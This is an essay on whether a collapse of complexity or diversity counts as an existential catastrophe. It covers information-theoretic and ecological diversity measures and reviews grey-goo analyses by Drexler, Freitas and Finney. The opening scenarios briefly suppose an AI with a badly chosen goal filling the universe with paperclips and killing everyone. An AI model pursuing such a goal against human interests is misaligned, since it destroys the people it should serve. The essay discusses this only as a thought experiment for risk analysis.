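# Loss of complexity or diversity as a kind of existential catastrophe

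## What it means for complexity or diversity to collapse

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity, or that permanently and drastically reduces the potential value of its future. Most writing on the subject concerns death and ruin from causes such as nuclear war, engineered plagues and asteroids. A smaller group of scenarios ends in sameness. In one, known as grey goo, machines that copy themselves out of whatever material surrounds them (replicators) turn the living world into more replicators. In another, an artificial intelligence with a badly chosen goal fills the reachable universe with paperclips. In the third, nobody dies early or suffers, but a flourishing civilisation works out what the happiest possible life would be and repeats it, experience for experience, on every planet it can reach.

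All three futures are enormous but contain almost no variety. The first two kill everyone, which makes them catastrophes regardless of their sameness. The futures also differ in the complexity of what they contain, since a human life is more complex than a paperclip. To say whether sameness is part of what goes wrong in them, we need a definition of existential catastrophe and a way to tell how much complexity or diversity a world has.

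### Permanence and lost potential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined such a risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk is realized.

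Permanence is central to this definition. Bostrom's examples of global but endurable disasters include threats to the Earth's biodiversity, a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, and a worldwide dark age that eventually passes. He also leaves biodiversity loss off his list of possible causes of sudden human extinction because he thinks that outcome too unlikely. So biodiversity loss is not an existential catastrophe in his sense unless it permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

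The other part is the loss of potential, meaning what would otherwise have come to exist. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 more human lives. He uses "humanity" to cover any intelligent life that descends from Earth, by evolution or by design. Descendants who no longer resembled *Homo sapiens* might be a fine outcome, and Bostrom adds that permanently preventing such change could itself be an existential catastrophe. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. In "flawed realization", one of his four classes, humanity gains nearly the greatest possible control over nature and then uses it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. The endlessly repeated happy life would fit in this class, if it fits his scheme at all.

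"Potential" is ambiguous, though. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers whether a definition should be based on lost potential or on lost expected value, which is the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice matters for uniform futures. A civilisation that repeats one life because it likes doing so could stop tomorrow, so in one sense its potential is intact. But if there is no real chance that it will stop, the expected value of anything else it might have done is lost.

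### Structure and noise

Complexity here means the amount of organised structure within a thing or system. Diversity is a property of collections, and it depends on how many types there are, how evenly the members are spread across them, and how much the types differ. Either can exist without the other. A warehouse filled with a million copies of one great novel has no diversity, even though the novel is complex. A bucket of pebbles may contain many shapes and colours with very little organisation.

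Complexity is harder to measure than diversity. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a 1995 *Scientific American* editorial that mentioned a list of 31 definitions of complexity. The two best-known candidates from information theory fail as measures of it in the same way.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain one is about the next item drawn from a source. If the possible items have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, and it is greatest when every item is equally likely. Randomly typed text has higher entropy than a novel, because in English *e* is more likely than *z* and *u* nearly always follows *q*.

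The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object, written as a string of zeros and ones, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a program of a few words can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter program, so the program has to contain the whole record. Its complexity is therefore about a million bits, which is the maximum for a string of that length, apart from a small overhead. Yet Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) point out in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* that nobody would call the coin tosses complex in the ordinary sense, because they have no structure.

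Anyone who judged futures by either measure would have to prefer random noise to music. They would also have to rank highest the state cosmologists expect at the end of the universe, a thin gas of particles spread evenly at random. Entropy rises until the universe reaches that state, but complexity in the everyday sense does not. Modis cites the physicist Murray Gell-Mann for the view that complexity can grow along with entropy only up to a point, after which the system is too disordered to sustain it.

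To fix this, Gell-Mann and his colleague Seth Lloyd define the *effective complexity* of a thing as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out random or incidental features. Separating the regularities from those other features is difficult, but Ay and colleagues give a precise version of the definition. For a string $x$, a "theory" is a probability distribution over strings that might have produced $x$. A theory's length, $K$, is the size of the shortest program that computes it, and its entropy, $H$, measures how much it leaves to chance. A good theory makes $x$ a typical outcome, and its total $K + H$ hardly exceeds the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$. The effective complexity of $x$ is the smallest $K$ among the good theories.

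For the coin tosses, the chosen theory is "all strings of this length are equally likely". Stating it requires only the length, $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits plus some smaller terms. A million tosses therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits but an effective complexity of very roughly twenty. The million ones also have low effective complexity, because their whole description is short. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length, so the measure is not low for every string.

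Effective complexity depends on the observer, because someone has to decide what counts as a regularity before the complexity can be calculated. Their example is a scientist who thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, a constant of physics, is about 1/137. This scientist will accept only theories that account for the value, and so will tend to find more effective complexity in the universe than a colleague who attributes the value to chance.

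The physicist Charles Bennett took a different route. His *logical depth* is, roughly, the time that a near-shortest program needs in order to produce the object. A row of ones is shallow because a short program prints it at once. Coin tosses are shallow too, because the program just copies out what it already contains. Deep objects are the ones with a short recipe and a long cooking time. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) credits depth with getting both of those cases right, and objects that it gets others wrong: some highly organised things may have all their organisation in a long description and need little running time, and these come out shallow. Nor can any program compute the depth of an arbitrary string. (The same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people make do with approximations.)

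A theorem called the slow growth law supports depth as a notion of organised structure. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that, under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. No similar law protects depth once it exists, since wiping a string to zeros takes very little time. If depth is even approximately the right notion, organised structure is slow to build but can be lost quickly.

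### What copies add

These ideas give a fairly exact sense in which a universe of copies contains little. Suppose that the shortest description of some object $x$ is $K(x)$ bits long. To describe $N$ copies of it one does not need $N$ descriptions. One description will do, together with the number $N$ and a short instruction to repeat. Writing $N$ in binary takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so, leaving aside where the copies are,

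$$K(N \text{ copies of } x) \lesssim K(x) + \log_2 N.$$

The sign leaves out a fixed overhead and some terms that grow even more slowly than the logarithm. The bound follows from a general inequality that Ay and colleagues use, under which the shortest description of two things together is no longer than the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first.

If one replicator takes a billion bits to describe, a million identical replicators take about a billion and twenty, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9. Each doubling of the population adds one bit. Even 10^50 copies, the sort of number that comes up in discussions of filling galaxies, would add only about 166 bits. A million objects with nothing in common, each as intricate as the replicator, would take a million billion bits.

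If the copies are scattered at random, a complete description must also include the position of each one, which adds a length proportional to $N$. But these extra bits are random, like a record of coin tosses. The one-line theory "copies of $x$, scattered at random" covers them, and effective complexity leaves out the exact positions as incidental.

The repeated unit $x$ can itself be complex. Adding a single bacterium to a bottle of sterile broth makes the bottle's contents far more complex, but a day later, when the broth is cloudy with descendants, it is hardly more complex than it was with one. The paperclip universe is poor in both complexity and diversity, since the unit is trivial and there is only one kind of it. The replicator may be a very intricate machine, and the loss is of everything it consumed. In the universe of the repeated happy life, each life may be as rich as any ever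 lived, so complexity within the unit survives completely and only diversity collapses.

### The effective number of types

Counting types is the obvious way to measure diversity, but it can mislead badly. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) gives the example of the great apes, whose eight living species range from about 7.5 billion humans, through some hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees, down to 800 Tapanuli orangutans. Because humans make up 99.99% of the total, Leinster remarks that it is arguably more accurate to say there is effectively one species of great ape.

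"Effectively" here refers to the effective number of types in a population, which is the number of *equally common* types that would give the same diversity. Shannon entropy takes abundance into account but is not an effective number, so *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) rejects it as a diversity measure. If a world with a million equally common types loses half of them, its entropy falls by only 5%, from 19.9 bits to 18.9, while its effective number of types falls by half.

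The remedy is a family of measures that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. If the types make up fractions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the population, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but as $q$ approaches 1 its value approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy (with natural logarithms), which is used as $D_1$. If there are $n$ equally common types, $D_q = n$ for every $q$. The parameter $q$ sets how much rare types matter. At $q = 0$ they matter as much as common ones, so $D_0$ is the number of types. As $q$ grows they matter less, and in the limit $D_\infty$ depends only on the share of the most common type. If individuals are drawn at random in pairs, $D_2$ is the expected number of pairs needed to get two of the same type.

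If four species have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the squares of the shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so $D_2$ is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The first species might then spread until it has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

| Order | 40, 30, 20, 10% | 97, 1, 1, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $D_0$ (count) | 4 | 4 |
| $D_1$ | 3.60 | 1.18 |
| $D_2$ | 3.33 | 1.06 |
| $D_\infty$ | 2.50 | 1.03 |

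The community has become very nearly a monoculture, a population of near-identical members, by every measure in the table except the count, which has not changed.

Leinster says that no value of $q$ is right or wrong, and that it is safest to plot $D_q$ against $q$ and look at the whole curve. This also makes it harder for anyone to pick the number that suits them. For catastrophes, I would emphasize that the orders detect two different losses. High orders detect *dominance*, where one type crowds out the rest, but barely change when the last specimen of a rare type dies. $D_0$ detects only *extinction*. If a replicator ate everything except a few walled gardens, the number of species would stay high while the diversities of higher order fell close to 1. Whether those gardens survive is very important if permanence matters.

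### Similarity

Hill numbers also treat any two types as wholly different, which is a serious defect for this subject. Suppose the paperclip-making AI stamps a serial number on every clip. If each serial number counts as a new type, the universe has as many equally common types as paperclips, so its diversity is enormous at every order.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists conditions that ecologists have wanted a diversity measure to meet. Merging two identical species into one should change nothing, and making species more similar should lower the diversity. To build this in, Leinster and the mathematician Christina Cobbold proposed in 2012 that one first score every pair of types for similarity, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The scores form a table, $Z$. For each type one then works out how similar it is, on average, to an individual picked at random from the population.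 Leinster calls this average the type's *ordinariness*, $(Zp)_i$. A rare thorn bush in a landscape full of other thorn bushes is ordinary, even if its own species is scarce. The diversity of order $q$ becomes

$$D_q^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i \,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)},$$

and when different types have no similarity at all this is the Hill number again.

For two equally common types with similarity $z$, the formula reduces to $2/(1+z)$ at every order. This gives two effective types if they share nothing, 1.33 if they are half alike, and one if they are identical. The measure now handles the serial-numbered paperclips correctly. If there are a million equally common types and any two are 90% similar, each has an ordinariness of almost exactly 0.9, so the effective number is about 1/0.9, or 1.1. Adding more types of the same sort cannot raise it above 1/0.9.

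Accounting for similarity between species can narrow the gap in diversity between two communities or reverse it. Leinster uses butterfly counts from an Ecuadorian rain forest, where DeVries and colleagues recorded six species in the canopy and the understorey. If all species are treated as wholly distinct, the canopy is more diverse, with 3.7 effective species at order 2 against 3.2 in the understorey. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of a single genus. If species of the same genus are treated as half alike, the canopy has 2.4 effective species and the understorey has 2.8.

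The similarities in the table $Z$ have to be based on something. For butterflies, they could be based on genes, ancestry or behaviour, and Leinster notes that different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same community. He also insists that using the plain Hill number doesn't avoid the choice, because it amounts to the extreme choice of treating distinct types as completely dissimilar. For human lives or experiences, there is no agreed table. Two lives that differ only in the colour of the front door presumably have a similarity close to 1, but it is unclear what number to give two happy marriages or two careers in mathematics.

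Even if everyone accepted the table, a fall in measured diversity would not by itself be a loss of anything worth having. The eradication of smallpox removed a type of virus from circulation, and hardly anyone regrets it. Or suppose a civilisation leaves the Earth exactly as it is and fills the lifeless remainder of the galaxy with copies of one contented village. $D_2$ for the whole drops almost to 1, though no type has disappeared and nobody is worse off. This happens because the measures depend on proportions, so adding many copies of one type can lower them just as destroying the other types would.

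Whether that is bad is a question about value. Bostrom writes that what counts as a risk "depends on an evaluation". For simplicity, he assumes that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, though he allows that the assumption could be relaxed. Under this assumption, the universe of one repeated happy life loses no value through repetition, even though its effective number is about 1.

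## Grey goo and the limits on self-replicating machines

Grey goo would turn the living world into copies of one machine. Whether that could happen depends mostly on engineering and physics. Someone would have to build a machine that can copy itself using whatever material it finds, and the copies would have to spread too fast for anything to stop them.

The mathematician John von Neumann first showed that self-reproducing machines are possible in theory. His scheme keeps the instructions separate from the machinery that carries them out, much as a cell keeps its DNA separate from its proteins. In *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) imagined a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson warned that, used unwisely, the technology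 "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

Dyson was not very worried. He assumed that people would always control the programs, and he expected them to restrict the machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, perhaps leaving corals and oysters to collect minerals from the sea. The machines would work mostly on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, using sunlight and rock. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call Dyson perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the concern, though since the 1910s writers had been imagining machines that displace all living things.

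### Drexler's bottle

K. Eric Drexler moved the idea to the molecular scale in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he coined the term "grey goo". His replicator is built around an assembler, a device that builds things molecule by molecule. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he estimates that the replicator's parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, including about 100 million for a simple computer, then assumes a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

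Drexler then imagines one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and exceeds 68 billion after ten hours, whereas the original alone would have made only 36 copies. In less than a day the replicators would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. These figures are correct. A replicator of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2×10^-17 kg, so a ton is about 5×10^19 replicators. Reaching that number takes 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours.

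The bottle would run out of chemicals long before that, and Drexler used the example to show the limits of exponential growth as well as its speed. Later in the book, he describes two dangers from replicators that can use the living world as raw material. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the Earth in inedible foliage. Or tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

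Grey goo need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to stress that machines capable of wiping out all life could still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They would be superior in evolutionary terms, having outcompeted everything else, but that would not make them valuable. The same holds in any future full of copies, where the number of copies of a thing reflects how good it is at getting copied, not whether it is worth having. But a field of crabgrass is also a monoculture, and Drexler still finds the goo worse, so sameness can't be his whole complaint.

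In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide public with an essay in Wired magazine. The essay started an argument about whether to give up research into such machines altogether. The argument lacked any estimate of how fast the goo could spread.

### Two hours to eat the biosphere

In the spring of 2000, Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000). He worked at Zyvex, a company whose stated goal was to build a limited kind of assembler. Freitas prefers the term "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, to "grey goo". He starts from the fastest growth imaginable and then examines what would slow it down.

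Freitas first considers where the machines would get their material and energy. Designs for molecular machines at the time relied heavily on diamond-like carbon, and carbon is about a thousand times scarcer in the Earth's crust than in living things. Ordinary rock also contains very little energy. Its radioactivity provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas estimates that a working nanorobot needs 10^5 watts or more for the same volume. Living matter, such as a forest, would be a rich source of both carbon and fuel for replicators.

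Freitas puts the carbon in all living things at 1.1×10^15 kg. Life is about 23% carbon by weight, so total biomass is roughly 5×10^15 kg. If the machines were made almost entirely of carbon, they could turn at most about 23% of that biomass, or 1.2×10^15 kg, into more of themselves, and the rest would be left as lifeless sludge.

The smallest plausible replicator, in his estimate, has two robot arms of four million atoms each and a simple computer, and comes to at least 70 million atoms in all. It would weigh about 1.7×10^-18 kg, roughly as much as the smallest cells that can live independently. An arm can place about a million molecules a second, so Freitas puts the shortest realistic copying time, τ, at 100 seconds. With nothing to hold it back, a population that starts with mass $M_0$ grows as

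$$M(t) = M_0\,e^{t/\tau}.$$

The machines must grow by a factor of about 7×10^32 to reach their final mass. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the time needed is 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

This formula makes the population grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, in each copying time. That is possible only if every finished part of a new machine starts work immediately, before the machine is complete. If each machine has to be finished before it starts work, the population only doubles every 100 seconds, and the 109 doublings needed take about three hours. Arms moving a hundred times faster might cut τ to one second and the total to 76 seconds, but Freitas thinks this is probably unachievable because of the heat and errors it would cause.

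His biomass estimate hardly matters at this stage, since halving it would make the machines finish only about 70 seconds sooner. It matters much more once heat is the limit, because the time then grows in proportion to the amount of material converted.

### Distance and scarce elements

Real replicators would also have to travel to their food. Freitas assumes that they drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second, which is also close to the top speed such tiny machines could reach under their own power. Spreading around the world from one place would then take about a month. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to six hours, and using a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Distance therefore offers almost no protection against a well-equipped attacker, though it offers considerable protection against an accident in a single laboratory.

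The machines may also run short of ingredients. The designs Freitas examined use eight elements, some in much higher proportions than living things do. The worst case is sulphur, which makes up as much as 8% of the weight of some designs but only about 0.2% of a human body. A machine short of sulphur could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. If that held throughout, the two hours would become three and a half days. Freitas compares this to open-ocean plankton, whose growth is limited by a shortage of iron. But designers could probably reduce the problem by choosing different materials, so the shortage offers only weak protection.

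Very slow goo would also have to outpace plant regrowth. Freitas estimates that this would require the machines to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly forests and oceans would respond.

Self-replicating machines might do serious damage without consuming everything. Freitas thinks the highest near-term risk could come from simpler replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the asphalt and rubber in the world's roads and tyres. He estimates that road asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as all living things. These replicators would ruin much infrastructure but leave most of the living world intact, and he expects regular monitoring and decontamination could deal with them.

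### Waste heat

Heat is the most important limit in the paper. Every machine gives off heat as it works, and a large enough population working at full speed would boil the water and burn the organic matter it needs to consume.

The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the hotter it is, the more it radiates. In a steady state, the heat from the machines plus the heat from the Sun must equal the heat radiated:

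$$P_{\text{machines}} + P_{\text{sun}} = 4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4.$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the Earth, $T$ its surface temperature, $\sigma$ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and $\varepsilon$ a number close to 1 that measures how well the surface radiates. With no machines, Freitas's version of the formula gives a temperature of about 281 K, or 8°C. If the temperature must not exceed 300 K, the machines can give off at most about 5×10^16 watts in total.

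Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. At that rate, a population that copies itself every 100 seconds reaches the ceiling when it weighs about 5×10^10 kg, or 0.001% of the world's biomass. In the unlimited model, it reaches that mass in less than two hours. After that, total heat output has to stay constant, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The last 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

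The machines would have to work even more slowly to avoid detection. Consuming the biosphere would take about 20 months if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas put close to the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists. Faster machines run hotter, so they would be detected sooner. The heat would also be concentrated where the machines were consuming biomass. The energy from burning the entire biosphere would warm the oceans and land by about a hundredth of a degree if it spread evenly through them, but if it stayed within the machines and the biomass, it would heat those by thousands of degrees. People could therefore use infrared satellites to look for hot spots instead of waiting for the average temperature to rise.

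But the seven months and the 20 months both look too long on Freitas's own figures. His heat calculation counts the whole biosphere as finished machines, although he had earlier limited the machines to 23% of it. It also assigns all of the heat to the last doubling, when only half of the machines would be built. With the 23% limit, the total heat released is 1.2×10^15 kg × 100 MJ/kg, or about 1.2×10^23 joules. That is close to the 10^23 joules that he says would come from burning the entire biosphere, which supports the lower total. His method implies about ten times as much, but machines powered only by the biomass they consume cannot release much more energy than it contains.

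The correction greatly changes how much warning there would be. The table gives the time the machines would spend at the 300 K ceiling for three levels of efficiency.

| Heat released per kg of machine | By Freitas's method | With the 23% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | about 7 months | about 4 weeks |
| 10 MJ | about 3 weeks | under 3 days |
| 0.1 MJ | about 5 hours | about 40 minutes |

The slower scenario takes a little under five months instead of 20. Even the 300 K ceiling allows 19°C of warming above the temperature the model gives for an Earth without goo.

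### Seabed, air and rock

Replicators could also grow somewhere else first and attack living things later. Freitas works through three versions of this.

In the first scenario, "grey plankton" multiply on the seabed, where methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things, and then come ashore. Freitas calculates that thermometers could detect the plankton's heat before the plankton had used a billionth of that carbon. In the "grey lichen" scenario, solar-powered machines made of silicon, aluminium and other common elements spread over bare rock. They would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things, because sunlight is a weak source of power compared with food.

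"Grey dust" is much faster. These machines float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight. Building a machine almost entirely from the elements in air would be very difficult, though Freitas thinks it may be possible in theory. Starting from one such machine, the dust could block all sunlight in two days, using only about 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. Existing instruments would detect the dust once it blocked 1% of the sky, and the sky would be completely dark three and a half hours later. More sensitive dust monitors might detect it earlier.

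The dust's growth stops being exponential once the machines shade one another, and Freitas argues that defenders could then catch up. He proposes a clean-up in which tiny robots launched from a million sites would sweep the entire atmosphere in about a day, carrying a net with holes less than half a thousandth of a millimetre wide. So the paper's general conclusion that every scenario allows early detection depends, at least in this case, on having a very advanced defence ready before the attack begins.

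### Detection and defence

Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas's paper for bringing numbers to the debate but rejected its reassuring conclusion on several grounds. He was writing on a mailing list whose members had discussed these scenarios at length.

He thought the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that the goo could take over the biosphere without anyone noticing. People would notice the loss of New York regardless of the average temperature. If the goo could not stay hidden, spreading so slowly would have no advantage.

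He also questioned the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler had offered it for systems in which saving energy was not a main aim, whereas goo that had to avoid overheating would need to save energy above all. Plants use only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory. Freitas replies that early machines would be inefficient, and that no known design comes close to that. But as Finney points out, this reply is reassuring only about immature technology. At 10 MJ per kilogram, he calculated, the seven months becomes about three weeks. With the correction made above, it is less than three days.

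Finney overstated one point when he wrote that the most efficient machines could finish in minutes, perhaps in 76 seconds. The 76-second figure assumes a one-second copying time and no heat limit. Even at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, heat would slow the machines somewhat, and the 100-second copying time alone accounts for two hours.

His best objection is that noticing the goo does not stop it. Freitas proposes a standing force of defensive robots, which he says would have three advantages: it could be in place beforehand, it would not have to copy itself, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. He imagines about 10^21 robots protecting all plants, animals and fungi by inspecting every cell about once a year. The robots would fill 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the power humanity was generating at the time.

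Such a defence would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Finney noted the mismatch between defenders that can enter and check any cell on Earth and attackers that are less efficient than grass. He thought the goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone had built the defence. He also found it odd to assume that destructiveness favours the defenders, since people usually worry that an attacker can destroy freely while the defender has to keep something alive.

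Freitas concedes that if attackers multiply quietly and then switch from copying to destroying, only the first of his three advantages remains fully effective. His calculation therefore shows that there would probably be a warning, but not that anyone could act on it in time. The length of the warning depends heavily on an efficiency that nobody has measured.

### Whether the chemistry allows it

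All of these estimates assume that such a machine could exist. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it could not, because the laws of chemistry rule out self-replicating nanobots whose ability to assemble molecules is much different from that of living things.

Drexler's reply starts with an argument from biology that goes back to *Engines of Creation*, and which Umbrello and Baum (2018) repeat in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*. The ribosomes in every cell build proteins by following instructions in RNA, so molecular machinery that manufactures to a plan is possible.

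This shows less than it may seem to, because Smalley's argument, in the form given above, already allows for machines that work as life does. Grey goo requires a machine that does much better, one that can consume every kind of living matter and turn it into something like diamond. The fastest bacteria take 900 to 1,200 seconds to copy themselves, around ten times as long as Freitas's replicator. They digest only certain foods, and they need the right temperature and acidity. If Smalley was right, artificial replicators would have roughly these kinds of limits, and the two-hour calculation would describe something impossible. If he was wrong, molecular machines could do more than the ribosome does.

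Experiments had not settled the matter when Umbrello and Baum reviewed atomically precise manufacturing, the technology an assembler would need to put every atom of a material in its intended place. The technology did not exist in 2018, and they allowed that it might never exist, but they saw signs of progress. Scanning tunnelling microscopes can move single atoms into chosen positions, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three chemists for molecules whose movements can be controlled. Moving a few atoms with a laboratory instrument is still very far from building a free-living machine that places a million a second.

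Most nanotechnology researchers had meanwhile turned to more modest goals, and some ethicists argued that discussing such remote possibilities lends them credibility and distracts from more immediate problems. Umbrello and Baum reply that a technology is easiest to govern while it is young, before institutions and careers depend on it, and that even an unlikely outcome deserves some attention if it would be bad enough. They also admit that a drawback of starting early is that nobody yet knows the details a good rule would have to cover.

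### Factories that cannot get loose

Even if atomically precise manufacturing turns out to be possible, its builders would have little reason to make anything like grey goo. Drexler himself was saying so by 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that the benefits he had promised do not require free-living replicators.

They propose a nanofactory instead of a swarm of tiny independent machines. This desktop-sized plant would hold specialised devices in fixed positions, passing parts to one another as on an assembly line. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow very quickly. But the devices inside could not move about, feed on natural materials or gradually mutate. Freitas and Merkle, who quote the paper at length, agree that such factories could be inherently safe.

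The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix directed research, explained the difference by listing what a piece of goo would need. It would need a way to move through the environment, a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, a full set of its own blueprints, a computer to read them, a metabolism to break down whatever it found, and the equipment to build a copy. The tiny fabricators in a nanofactory have only the last of these, and they stop working when removed from the factory.

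The Center concluded from this that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. "Absolutely" is too strong, because the argument shows only that the accident would require several difficult pieces of engineering that the factory does not need, though that is a good reason to think it very unlikely. Freitas had reached much the same view four years earlier. He thought that goo would take either a long and deliberate effort or experiments intended to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve.

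The press notice for Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper was titled *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), which overstated their result. They had refuted the idea that useful nanotechnology must pass through a dangerous stage, but they accepted that someone could build runaway replicators, though with great difficulty and little incentive. The text of the notice also describes such replicators as "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". Drexler said in the same year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

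The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on nanotechnology on 29 July 2004. The then Prince of Wales had asked it to look into the field's "enormous environmental and social risks", and newspapers had given grey goo heavy coverage. The report judged self-replicating machines too far in the future to concern regulators. This judgement leaves open whether such machines are possible.

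### Deliberate misuse

The remaining possibility is that someone builds the goo on purpose. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, considers abuse a greater danger than accidents for new technologies in general, because engineers try to make their products reliable and companies want to avoid lawsuits.

It is hard to say who would want to build grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military or commercial use for it and only a limited use for terrorists, though it might be used for blackmail. A weapon that consumed everything would also destroy its owner's country. Phoenix and Drexler expected other weapons made with the same technology to be easier to build and more attractive to governments, and thought arms control should concentrate on those. The Center was more worried about irresponsible hobbyists. It compared the danger to computer viruses, which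 skilled programmers write and publish and much less skilled people then release, sometimes for fun.

The comparison works only if others could easily build a replicator from a published design, which could be true in a world with cheap nanofactories. The difficulty of inventing the first replicator would then be poor protection, because only one person would have to overcome it.

People who accepted the danger disagreed about what to do. Joy's essay raised the option of "relinquishing" the technology. Freitas and Merkle argue that this would make the world more dangerous, because a ban would not stop everyone and would mostly hold back responsible groups who might otherwise develop a defence. When Joy read about Freitas's defensive robots, he replied that such a shield seemed so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone attempting to deploy it. By late 2003 he had moved some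 way towards the opposing view, saying that the technologies would not stop on their own and that the good guys needed a head start.

Both positions have some merit. A defence made up of 10^21 robots that can enter any living cell would itself be frightening, especially if someone else took control of it. But relinquishment works only if nearly everyone complies for a very long time, and the people most likely to cheat are the ones to worry about.

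The two sides disagree less about a narrower ban. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in hardware, by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision. He would have allowed computer simulations to continue, along with biological research, which already had its own rules. He also wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface for unexplained heat, and a long-term research programme on defences. Phoenix and Drexler agreed that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Such a ban would sacrifice little if they are right that manufacturing does not need these machines.

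The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, had meanwhile drafted guidelines for developers, with Freitas and Merkle among the participants. Their central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle describe several ways to ensure this. A machine could depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or it could need to receive some of its instructions by broadcast. Its makers could also encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. Machines with these safeguards could not evolve, but some replicators might be built without them.

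Nearly thirty years after his lecture, Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps a bit too cautious, but added that people could relax them as they gained experience. The guidelines were voluntary, however, so they bound only those willing to follow them. A company can prevent an accident with its own machines by making them depend on an artificial vitamin, but that doesn't stop a hobbyist from building machines without that dependence.

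In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that required a safety study covering self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments. The version that became law called only for a one-time study of whether molecular self-assembly is technically feasible for making materials and devices. According to Freitas and Merkle, the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds objected that this requirement, read narrowly, would produce no new information, because researchers had already demonstrated self-assembling devices.

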